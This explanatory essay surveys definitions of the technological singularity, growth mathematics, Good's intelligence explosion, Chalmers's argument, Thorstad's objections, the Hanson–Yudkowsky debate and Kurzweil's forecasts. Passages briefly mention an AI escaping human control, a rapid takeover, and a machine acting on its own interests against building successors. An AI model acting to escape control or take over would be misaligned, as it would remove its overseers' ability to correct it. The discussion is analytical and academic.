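# The technological singularity: what the term means, and the forecasts that another one is near

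## What "singularity" means in mathematics and in forecasting

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history that new technology, most often artificial intelligence (AI), would bring about. Writers on the subject agree on little else. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes it as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation, a definition broad enough to include the coming of agriculture. Narrower definitions place the break in people's ability to foresee the future, the pace at which machines improve, the growth rate of the economy or, on the most literal reading, growth itself, which becomes infinite.

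These claims are independent, though people often conflate them when arguing about them. Sandberg complained in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) that the word had led people to assume that a technological singularity must include a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical.

### Growth with a date and growth without one

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value or stops behaving smoothly. The usual example is the function 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001 but has no value at x = 0. If a quantity climbs towards infinity as a particular date approaches, mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

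Exponential growth, however fast, has no date at which the quantity becomes infinite. A quantity that doubles every 15 years is 1,024 times its starting size after 150 years and more than a million times after 300. No year is special, because the quantity takes 15 years to double from any starting year.

Now suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 15 years, then 7.5, then 3.75 and so on. The total never exceeds 30 years, however many periods we add, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 30. This is hyperbolic growth. The size after t years is the starting size multiplied by 30/(30 − t), and at t = 30 the formula divides by zero.

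The doubling times do not have to halve for growth to reach infinity in a finite time. If each doubling takes only 10 per cent less time than the last, the total is still finite, at 150 years. But if the doublings take 15 years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, their times shrink too slowly. Growth still speeds up for ever, but the total time has no limit, so there is no date at which growth becomes infinite.

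| Size, as a multiple of the start | Every doubling takes 15 years | Each doubling takes half as long as the last | Doublings take 15, 7.5, 5, 3.75 years and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 15 | year 15 | year 15 |
| 4 | year 30 | year 22.5 | year 22.5 |
| 8 | year 45 | year 26.3 | year 27.5 |
| 16 | year 60 | year 28.1 | year 31.3 |
| 1,024 | year 150 | 11 days before year 30 | year 44 |
| 1,048,576 | year 300 | 15 minutes before year 30 | year 54 |

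The two accelerating columns agree on the first two doublings. A forecaster with only those two data points could not tell a curve that reaches infinity in year 30 from one that never does.

Sandberg expresses this in one equation, X′ = gX^φ. Here X is the stock of knowledge or technology, X′ is its growth per unit of time, g is a constant, and the exponent φ measures how strongly the existing stock speeds up further additions. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, the stock keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate. If φ is above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. The halved doubling times correspond to φ = 2, and the 10 per cent reduction to a φ of about 1.15. Sandberg says the most solid finding of his survey is that even small increasing returns in a growth model can produce radical growth.

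### What an infinite result tells a modeller

Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg lists infinite progress among the meanings of "singularity" he found, but says few people, if any, consider it plausible. His one possible exception is the physicist Frank Tipler, who placed an infinite amount of information at the final collapse of the universe. When a model predicts an infinity, the usual interpretation is that the model stops applying some time before the predicted date. Sandberg compares this with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which both contain infinities. These mark the limits of the theories, and physicists still use the theories elsewhere. In 1960, *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, extended a curve of world population to infinity on 13 November 2026. Population has departed from that curve since about 1970.

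The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whose work Sandberg discusses, argue that in any plausible account, knowledge can neither reach infinity at a finite date in the future nor start from zero at a finite date in the past. Only a φ of exactly 1, which gives exponential growth, meets both conditions, so they reject all other values. Sandberg objects that they have no good reason to demand that a highly simplified model hold for all time. A model can fit the past and present well and fail later, and its fit to the record is a better test of it than whether it holds forever.

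That seems right, but it doesn't settle how useful the date is. In the example with halved doubling times, a limit that stops growth at 16 times the starting size does so in year 28, and a limit at a million times does so minutes before year 30. So if the model holds for several doublings, the date is a fair guide to when growth must change course. It doesn't predict what comes next, which could be a plateau, a collapse or steady growth at a faster pace. If the model fails after its first doubling, the date is off by 15 years. Roodman (2020), who applies an equation of this family to the world economy, reads the infinity as a sign of instability. He wrote that a future economic explosion "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big," in a passage that Vox quoted.

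### Four terms for economic growth

Several versions of the singularity concern the economy and share a few terms. *World product* is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Open Philanthropy's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* puts it at $74 trillion in 2019, twice the figure for 2000. Its *doubling time*, the time it takes to double, was therefore 19 years, which corresponds to growth of about 3.7 per cent a year. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time in years, so an economy growing at 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing at 7 per cent doubles in about ten.

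*Elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 per cent change in another. If a laboratory adds 1 per cent to its staff and produces 0.4 per cent more inventions, the elasticity of inventions to staff is 0.4. Roodman uses the elasticity of an economy's growth rate to its size, which he calls the elasticity of growth to level. If an economy grows at 2 per cent a year, and would grow at 2.02 per cent if it were 1 per cent larger, this elasticity is 1, because 2.02 is 1 per cent more than 2. Such an economy doubles its growth rate whenever it doubles in size, as in the example that reaches infinity after 30 years. At an elasticity of zero, size has no effect on the growth rate and growth is exponential. Roodman's elasticity equals Sandberg's φ minus 1.

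*Elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. If machines become 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 0.5 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5, and machines and workers mainly complement each other. If firms instead use 2 per cent more, the elasticity is 2, and machines mainly replace workers.

Small differences in the elasticity of substitution have large effects once one input becomes abundant. Suppose the standard formula for combining inputs at a constant elasticity gives machines and workers equal weight, and the number of machines grows 100-fold while the number of workers stays the same. Output rises about 30-fold at an elasticity of 2 and tenfold at an elasticity of 1. At 0.5 it does not quite double, and no number of machines could make it more than double, because the workers have become a bottleneck,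 an input whose scarcity limits output.

### How the word came into forecasting

The word "singularity" entered this subject through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the resulting changes in human life. Ulam wrote that these appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their known form. The wording is Ulam's summary of the conversation, although in the previous sentence he quotes von Neumann directly on the possibility that humanity might lose its present curiosity about science.

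In complex analysis, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no single value, not even infinity. Ulam does not explain whether he meant the phrase in this technical sense. If he did, it suits a future without a discernible pattern better than growth without limit.

The present use begins with the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his January 1983 article in *Omni*, and he later recalled first using the term on a panel in 1982. He used it for a change caused by the creation of intelligences greater than human. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. The word therefore had two senses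 almost from the start, one about the pace of change and one about its cause.

In the *Omni* article, Vinge likened the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. The comparison combines two parts of a black hole that physicists distinguish. The Long Now Foundation describes the singularity as the extremely dense object at the centre, and the event horizon as the region where light disappears into the hole. An event horizon limits what an outside observer can see, but nothing there need be infinite. Vinge's claim that people today cannot foresee a world shaped by minds greater than their own resembles the horizon more than the centre. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2016) accepts that a rapid rise in machine intelligence might not be a singularity in the strict mathematical or physical sense, but finds the likeness close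 enough to keep the name.

### The senses in use

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI, divided the term's users into three schools, including one whose view he advocated. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil is the best-known member of the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves that can be used to predict when particular inventions will arrive. Yudkowsky calls Vinge's school the event horizon. Its core claim is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that the future after them is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what such a mind would do requires being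 as intelligent as it is. The third school expects an intelligence explosion, an idea of the statistician I. J. Good, in which minds improved by technology go on to improve the technology. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky mainly argues that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong event-horizon claim that nobody can predict what happens after that arrival. It also assumes that progress will keep its present pace after faster minds take it over, which contradicts the strong claim about an intelligence explosion.

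Sandberg also found that most uses fall into roughly these groups, but his full list has nine meanings. The other six are technology that speeds up its own development, the arrival of superhuman intelligence in itself, a shift to a new form of social or biological organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, infinite progress, and the inflexion point at which growth is fastest and begins to slow. By that last definition, a singularity can already have happened. David LePoire, for example, fitted curves to the history of physics and put the midpoint of the field's progress at 1925. Yudkowsky dismisses the inflexion-point definition because nothing follows from it beyond the definition itself.

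The economist Robin Hanson does not clearly fit into any of the three schools. He describes economic history as a series of growth modes, eras in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady interval. Hunting gave way to farming, and farming to industry. The economy grew more than a hundred times faster in each new mode than in the one before, and Hanson thinks another jump is possible within a century. Sandberg observes that this makes Hanson's account the only one he surveys with several singularities in the past.

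Most of the present debate involves five senses of the term. The observations in the last column of the table follow from the definitions. The camps have not agreed on them as tests, although the economist William Nordhaus has proposed tests for the sense that concerns output.

| Sense | What changes | What would count as its happening |
|---|---|---|
| Limit to prediction | How far people can foresee events | After smarter-than-human minds appear, methods of forecasting that used to work fail in most fields |
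| Intelligence explosion | Who improves AI, and how fast | AI systems design better AI systems, and each generation takes less time than the last |
| Accelerating change | The pace of technology in general | Each decade brings more technical change than the one before, in many fields at once |
| Jump to a faster growth mode | The doubling time of world product | World product doubles in weeks or months instead of about 20 years, then keeps to the new pace |
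| Infinite or ever-accelerating output | The growth rate itself, which keeps rising | Several doublings of world product in a row, each shorter than the last |

Some of these are much easier to check than others. Failed forecasts alone would be weak evidence of a limit to prediction because, as Sandberg points out, human experts are usually bad at long-range forecasting even without a singularity. A jump to a faster growth mode and ever-accelerating output both begin with a doubling that comes early, so only later doublings could distinguish them.

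### Accepting one sense and rejecting another

Hanson and Yudkowsky have debated the subject at length, and both expect very fast change eventually. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's explainer *What are the differences between a singularity*, Yudkowsky argued that the change would be sudden and start in one place, as an AI system improves itself, while Hanson argued that it would be more gradual and shared among many participants.

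One of Hanson's models shows how the economic claim can hold without a runaway of machines designing ever better machines. In it, Sandberg reports, machine intelligence raises economic growth at least tenfold and cuts the economy's doubling time to months, partly because factories can make machines to meet demand, while people take years to grow up. The model has no runaway because it does not assume that technology advances faster as the economy grows faster.

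Suppose world product begins to double every six months and keeps that pace for years. In Hanson's sense of the word, a singularity would have taken place. Someone who means an intelligence explosion could accept every figure and still disagree, if the machines were numerous but were not producing better successors at shorter and shorter intervals. Someone who means that output becomes infinite would also have to disagree, because a constant doubling time, whether six months or 15 years, gives exponential growth, which never reaches infinity at a particular date. Conversely, AI systems might improve one another ever faster while world product kept doubling every 20 years, if the rest of the economy depended on inputs that better AI could not replace.

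## The intelligence explosion and the limit to prediction

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out his idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

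Much of Good's argument follows from his definition, since a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity also beats them at designing machines. He still had to assume that people can build such a machine, that the improvements continue for many generations and that they come quickly. He also compared the machine with any one person, but machines are designed by teams who use what earlier teams have learned.

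Good's earlier piece (1962) shows why he didn't expect progress to stop at the human level. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, people could probably then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and a baby Newton would cost a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

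Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. This counts against his estimate of how hard the first machine would be to build, but it is little evidence about what would follow. He was vague about that, writing only that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", according to the quotations from his paper on organism.earth.

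### Vinge's routes, dates and signs

Vinge took over Good's runaway and attached new dates to it. In his 1993 essay he named four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
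- biological improvements to the human intellect.

He thought that building on human minds through networks and interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification, was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because people already have built-in solutions to the hardest problems. Of the projects of this kind, he thought the Internet was progressing fastest.

All the routes except the biological one depend largely on computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of that hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

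The experts Vinge cited disagreed about how close computer hardware was to matching the brain. At a workshop in 1992, most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years. Some thought the largest machines of the day were within a factor of 1,000 of it. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, in which case the machines might be short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that the singularity might never come if this second group was right.

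Vinge also listed symptoms to watch for. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs and leave the truly productive work to a shrinking elite. Radical ideas would also spread faster. He recalled that when he began writing, an idea could take decades to enter the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed more like 18 months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. These symptoms are weak tests because fast but ordinary progress would produce them too. They also would not show when the singularity would arrive. Vinge expected the triggering event to surprise perhaps even the researchers responsible for it.

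His signs that no singularity is coming are easier to check. If none were coming, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. The world would have very powerful machines, but none would ever wake up, and it would enjoy a golden age that was also an end of progress. Transistor counts did not level off in the early 2000s. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives 3,500 transistors for the best circuits of 1972 and 114 billion for those of 2022, an average of one doubling every two years.

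### Whether the claim concerns the event or our ignorance

Vinge called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This combines a claim that the world will change fundamentally with a claim that forecasters' existing models will fail, and either could be true without the other. People might work out the new pattern of events in advance, or forecasters might fail badly even if machines improve at a steady pace.

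Vinge's evidence that foresight fails was the experience of science-fiction writers who try to extrapolate carefully from known technology. They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" that was close. This limit depends on the observer, so somebody writing a year before the singularity, or with an enhanced mind, should be able to see further than Vinge could in 1993.

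Vinge's better argument distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. *Weak superhumanity* is a mind equivalent to a human one that runs much faster. *Strong superhumanity* is a mind that differs in quality. Vinge illustrated the difference by suggesting that a thousand years of thinking at a dog's level might never add up to one human insight. People can reason about fast humans using what they know of ordinary ones, but Vinge said he had only analogies for strongly superhuman minds, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals.

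Even so, he forecast that strongly superhuman minds would communicate much faster than speech or writing allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves. He also used a kind of argument about competition that is familiar to economists to claim that no government could prevent the singularity. Every advance in automation, he reasoned, brings such economic and military advantages that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

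Hanson responds to the idea of a wall by arguing that economists can say something about unprecedented situations, because their basic theory deals with scarcity, competition and trade in general. Nobody has ever copied a skilled worker at low cost, but economists can already use supply and demand to make a first prediction of what would happen to that worker's wage. The prediction holds only while there are separate agents who own things and cannot have everything they want. If minds merged, as Vinge describes, it would be harder to say what counts as a separate agent, though energy and materials would presumably stay scarce.

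The claim that we cannot predict what follows an intelligence explosion therefore looks stronger for details than for general constraints. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with chess. A weak player facing a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves, but can predict with some confidence who will win.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers, in a paper first published in 2010, rewrote Good's argument so that a critic could see exactly what to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

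1. *Equivalence*: there will be AI before long.
2. *Extension*: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. *Amplification*: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument could be right even if every forecast for this century is wrong. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

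Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. First, the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. Philosophers such as John Searle object that a perfect imitation of a mind might understand nothing. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

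Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people first reach AI. Brain emulation alone would not be enough, because making a copy of a brain more exact cannot make it more intelligent than the original. Machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, since researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers also thinks emulated brains would help researchers find a method they could extend.

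The amplification premise describes Good's intelligence explosion. If people can design a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine will be a better designer than they are, so it should be able to design one more intelligent than itself. The same holds for its successor, and so on up to AI++. This argument assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*.

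The thesis might fail if gains shrink quickly from one generation to the next. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 per cent gain that leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent. With the same first gain of 10 per cent, the results are very different if later gains shrink more slowly.

| Change in the percentage gain from one generation to the next | Highest level the series approaches, as a multiple of the start |
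|---|---|
| None | No limit; passes 100 in generation 49 |
| Falls by 1 per cent of itself | About 17,000 |
| Falls by 5 per cent of itself | About 7 |
| Falls by half | About 1.2 |

An explosion can therefore happen even if the gains shrink somewhat. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, Chalmers's illustrative figure, each generation's gain can be about 2 per cent smaller than the last and the series will still reach that level.

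Such calculations assume that there is a meaningful scale of intelligence. Chalmers acknowledges that many researchers doubt there is one, and that the argument could fail if the scale were changed. He also offers a version that avoids the word "intelligence" and requires only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and another ability that rises along with it.

The argument also leaves open how long each generation takes. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, in which faster computers design still faster computers and each doubling takes half as long as the last. If both happened together, with no physical limits, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time for one round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. If every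 round needs at least a month for building or testing, this cannot happen, however large the gains.

### What could stop the explosion

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three groups:

- *Structural obstacles*: intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, people are not quite able to build anything above themselves, or gains shrink from one generation to the next.
- *Correlation obstacles*: machines become ever better at programming, say, without becoming better at science, making peace or anything else people care about.
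- *Manifestation obstacles*: people or machines have the capacity to build more intelligent successors but do not use it.

Only manifestation obstacles are "defeaters" in Chalmers's sense. They include a lack of interest in going further, deliberate prevention, shortages of energy or money, and disasters such as nuclear war. Chalmers thinks the most likely is a lack of motivation or a motive to stop. For example, a machine might decide that building its own successor was against its interests. He doubts that prevention could last forever. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not try prevention, because that would make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

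Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, criticized it in a piece for the think tank IEET. He complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, and that "absent defeaters" meant absent anything that might get in the way. If it meant that, the conclusion would be close to empty. The published paper meets most of this complaint. It defines the three terms, at least roughly, and does not count structural obstacles as defeaters, so the argument fails if the proportionality thesis is false.

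### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, focuses on structural obstacles. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come near the human level. But he denies that there is good reason to expect their intelligence to grow ever faster until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such a strong claim starts with a low probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

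Thorstad thinks Chalmers gives far too little support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers mainly compares Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still could not have done his work.

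Thorstad's main positive argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, continued between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry put vastly more labour and money into research, the productivity of which fell 18-fold.

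The semiconductor figures weaken the case for one well-known model. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a case in which a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He assumed that intelligence becomes easier to improve as it rises, and he appealed to a history of regular doublings with roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort behind those doublings was far from constant.

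Progress can still accelerate when problems get harder. Commenters on an Effective Altruism Forum *Summary* of the paper replied that progress speeds up whenever the research done by AI systems grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose each doubling of ability takes twice as much research as the one before, but also lets the machines do four times as much research per month. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last. If each doubling instead takes four times as much research and lets the machines do only twice as much per month, it takes twice as long as the last. Economists have tried to measure how large the fishing-out effect is compared with the growth in research effort.

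Bottlenecks also limit growth. Thorstad observes that if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. He expects such bottlenecks in mining, building factories and generating power, which nobody will make thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong objection to unlimited growth or a takeover within hours, but a weaker one to more modest versions of the explosion, because research at ten times today's pace would still produce ten years of progress in one.

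Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom and that chips are running into problems with heat. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite growth, but doubts that the human brain is anywhere near the limit. Both can be right about physical limits, because chips could stop shrinking for decades while far more intelligent machines remained physically possible.

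Thorstad's last objection is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance. He cites work on weather forecasting, protein folding, chess and Go. Whether improvement looks linear depends heavily on the scale. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where every 400 points multiply the stronger player's odds by ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much better a machine has become at designing its successor.

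Participants in the forum discussion also argued about how long the acceleration has to last to count as a singularity. One commenter asked why a few days would not be enough, if people were no longer the most intelligent agents afterwards. A reply defending the paper compared a short burst to the growth of world population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break like crossing the edge of a black hole. By then the participants were arguing about the meaning of "singularity" as much as about machines. Machines might need only a modest lead to replace people as the most intelligent agents, but Chalmers's AI++ requires a gap like the one between a person and a mouse.

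*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position, which seems to fit these arguments best. It considers the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improving AI systems could quickly gain capabilities that matter for safety.

### One system against the whole economy

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether, if machines began to improve themselves quickly, the change would be sudden and local, which people came to call "foom", or gradual and shared. They disagreed about whether a single AI project could pull so far ahead that the rest of the world would no longer matter.

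Yudkowsky based his case on feedback. People have improved their tools, knowledge and institutions for thousands of years, but their brains have stayed much the same. An AI that could rewrite its own program would get better at making improvements, so each gain would help it find the next. He also pointed to human evolution. A human brain is only about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and follows a similar general plan, yet only humans build cities and rockets. He inferred that a few changes in design can make an enormous difference in what a mind can do.

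Hanson answered that useful innovations are mostly small and numerous, and that they rarely stay where they start because they spread through trade, imitation and leaks. Even farming and industry, which changed the growth rate of the whole economy, did not give the first farm or factory control of the world. He thought intelligence would similarly depend on accumulating a great deal of knowledge and many good methods, most of which AI developers could buy from one another. A project that tried to make everything for itself would be competing with the combined output of everyone who shared. Yudkowsky doubted that knowledge would transfer so easily, because a component made for one AI might be useless in another with a different design.

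The comparison with chimpanzees only partly supports Yudkowsky. A person who grew up alone in a forest would not build a rocket, because part of the human advantage comes from language and from what earlier generations have passed on, which is closer to Hanson's picture of shared improvement. Hanson's precedents are limited too, since no farm or factory could redesign itself at the speed of a computer. A machine could meet Good's definition by surpassing any one person and still not surpass the millions of people, firms and other machines that make up an economy.

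How far one project can pull ahead depends heavily on how quickly its improvements leak to rivals. A project that started with a millionth of the world's research capacity and doubled it every month, while everyone else took a year to double theirs, would overtake the rest of the world combined in about 22 months. If rivals could copy each improvement after three months, they would never be more than three doublings behind, and the project's advantage over a rival of similar size would stay at a factor of eight.

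## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Good, Chalmers and Thorstad argue mainly about whether an intelligence explosion could happen. Kurzweil is better known for his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He bases both dates mainly on the falling price of computing.

### One technology after another

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, accepts that no single technology improves for ever. Its progress follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat as the technology reaches its limits. Engineers then turn to another technology, which starts to improve quickly as the old one levels off. According to Kurzweil's law, overall progress across these successive technologies remains exponential or faster.

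Suppose each computing technology makes calculations a thousand times cheaper before it stalls, and a successor takes over every 20 years. The price of a calculation then falls a thousandfold every 20 years for as long as successors keep coming. It falls faster and faster if the intervals between successors keep shrinking, and stops falling for ten years if a successor arrives ten years late.

The law therefore holds only if successors arrive on time, and Kurzweil gives two reasons to expect that they will. People use the products of one stage to create the next, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. They also put more money into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. He argues that better tools alone would produce exponential growth, and that growing budgets make the growth rate itself rise. Neither reason accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, which is the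 core of Thorstad's case.

Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technological progress was doubling every decade, which would give the twenty-first century 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He seems to count each decade at the rate reached by its end, which gives 20 + 40 + 80 and so on, for a total of 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. Both figures are hard to test because nobody has a unit for measuring progress.

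In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book, Kurzweil (2005) restated this claim by predicting that the world would make another 20 years' worth of progress by 2014, and as much again in the seven years after that. Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that this reasoning soon becomes absurd. If each interval were half the last, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But a rate that doubles every decade doesn't lead to this result. The intervals would be roughly 13, 7, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and they shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total.

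### The price of computing

Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers, which shows how much computing speed $1,000 bought over the course of the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. His evidence that a new technology will arrive in time to continue the trend is therefore limited to four transitions in one industry.

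Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's plot of computer speed per dollar curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and it was doubling every year by the time he wrote. He called this double exponential growth.

He also gave a model of it. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, W′ = cW, where c is a constant. This is plain exponential growth, the case in which Sandberg's φ equals 1. Kurzweil then adds N, the spending on computing, which grows exponentially too. The equation becomes W′ = cNW, and the growth rate of knowledge rises in step with spending. The solution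 he prints is wrong, since its exponent grows only with the square of time, but the formula he fits to the data is a true double exponential:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This gives about 2.5 billion for 2000, 10^16 for 2023 and 10^26 for about 2049. The doubling time falls from 14 months in 2000 to eight months in 2045, but the result is finite at every date. The curve resembles the earlier example in which doublings take 15, 7.5, 5 and 3.75 years.

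Kurzweil calls it conservative to assume that computing power is proportional to knowledge, because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. If each unit of knowledge instead multiplied computing power by a fixed factor, both quantities would become infinite at a finite date. Whether the model contains a mathematical singularity therefore depends on how knowledge turns into computing power, which a chart of prices cannot show.

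### From hardware to human-level AI

To forecast AI from computing prices, Kurzweil estimates how much computing a brain does. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. By 2005 he was using 10^16, and he noted that some estimates were 100 times lower. If computing power doubles every year, an error of a factor of 100 would change the forecast date by less than seven years.

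Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not enough. He expected the software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain, because the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. *The Singularity Is Near* predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain by 2020, that scientists would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and that human-level AI would follow by the end of that decade. His criterion is the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He has bet on a machine passing it by 2029, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

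Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the software half of this argument in 2011. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, human-level software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or a way to create something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought the scientific understanding was unlikely by 2045 unless science accelerated massively. He and Greaves instead expected a "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argue that the brain gets harder to understand as researchers learn more, because research keeps revealing more variation among neurons. They also argue that a complete wiring diagram would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose flight nobody could simulate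 from a diagram of its anatomy alone.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book. Kurzweil (2006) had already answered the point about complexity in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, where he argued that the design of the brain has to fit into the genome, which compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. By his estimate, that makes the design about a billion times simpler than the brain that grows from it. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* counters that neuroscientists and geneticists have spent years discovering deeper and deeper levels of complexity.

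The genome argument limits how long the design can be, but not how hard it is to understand. A few lines of computer code can produce behaviour that nobody can predict without running them. A genome also needs a living cell to build a brain, and the brain must then learn for years.

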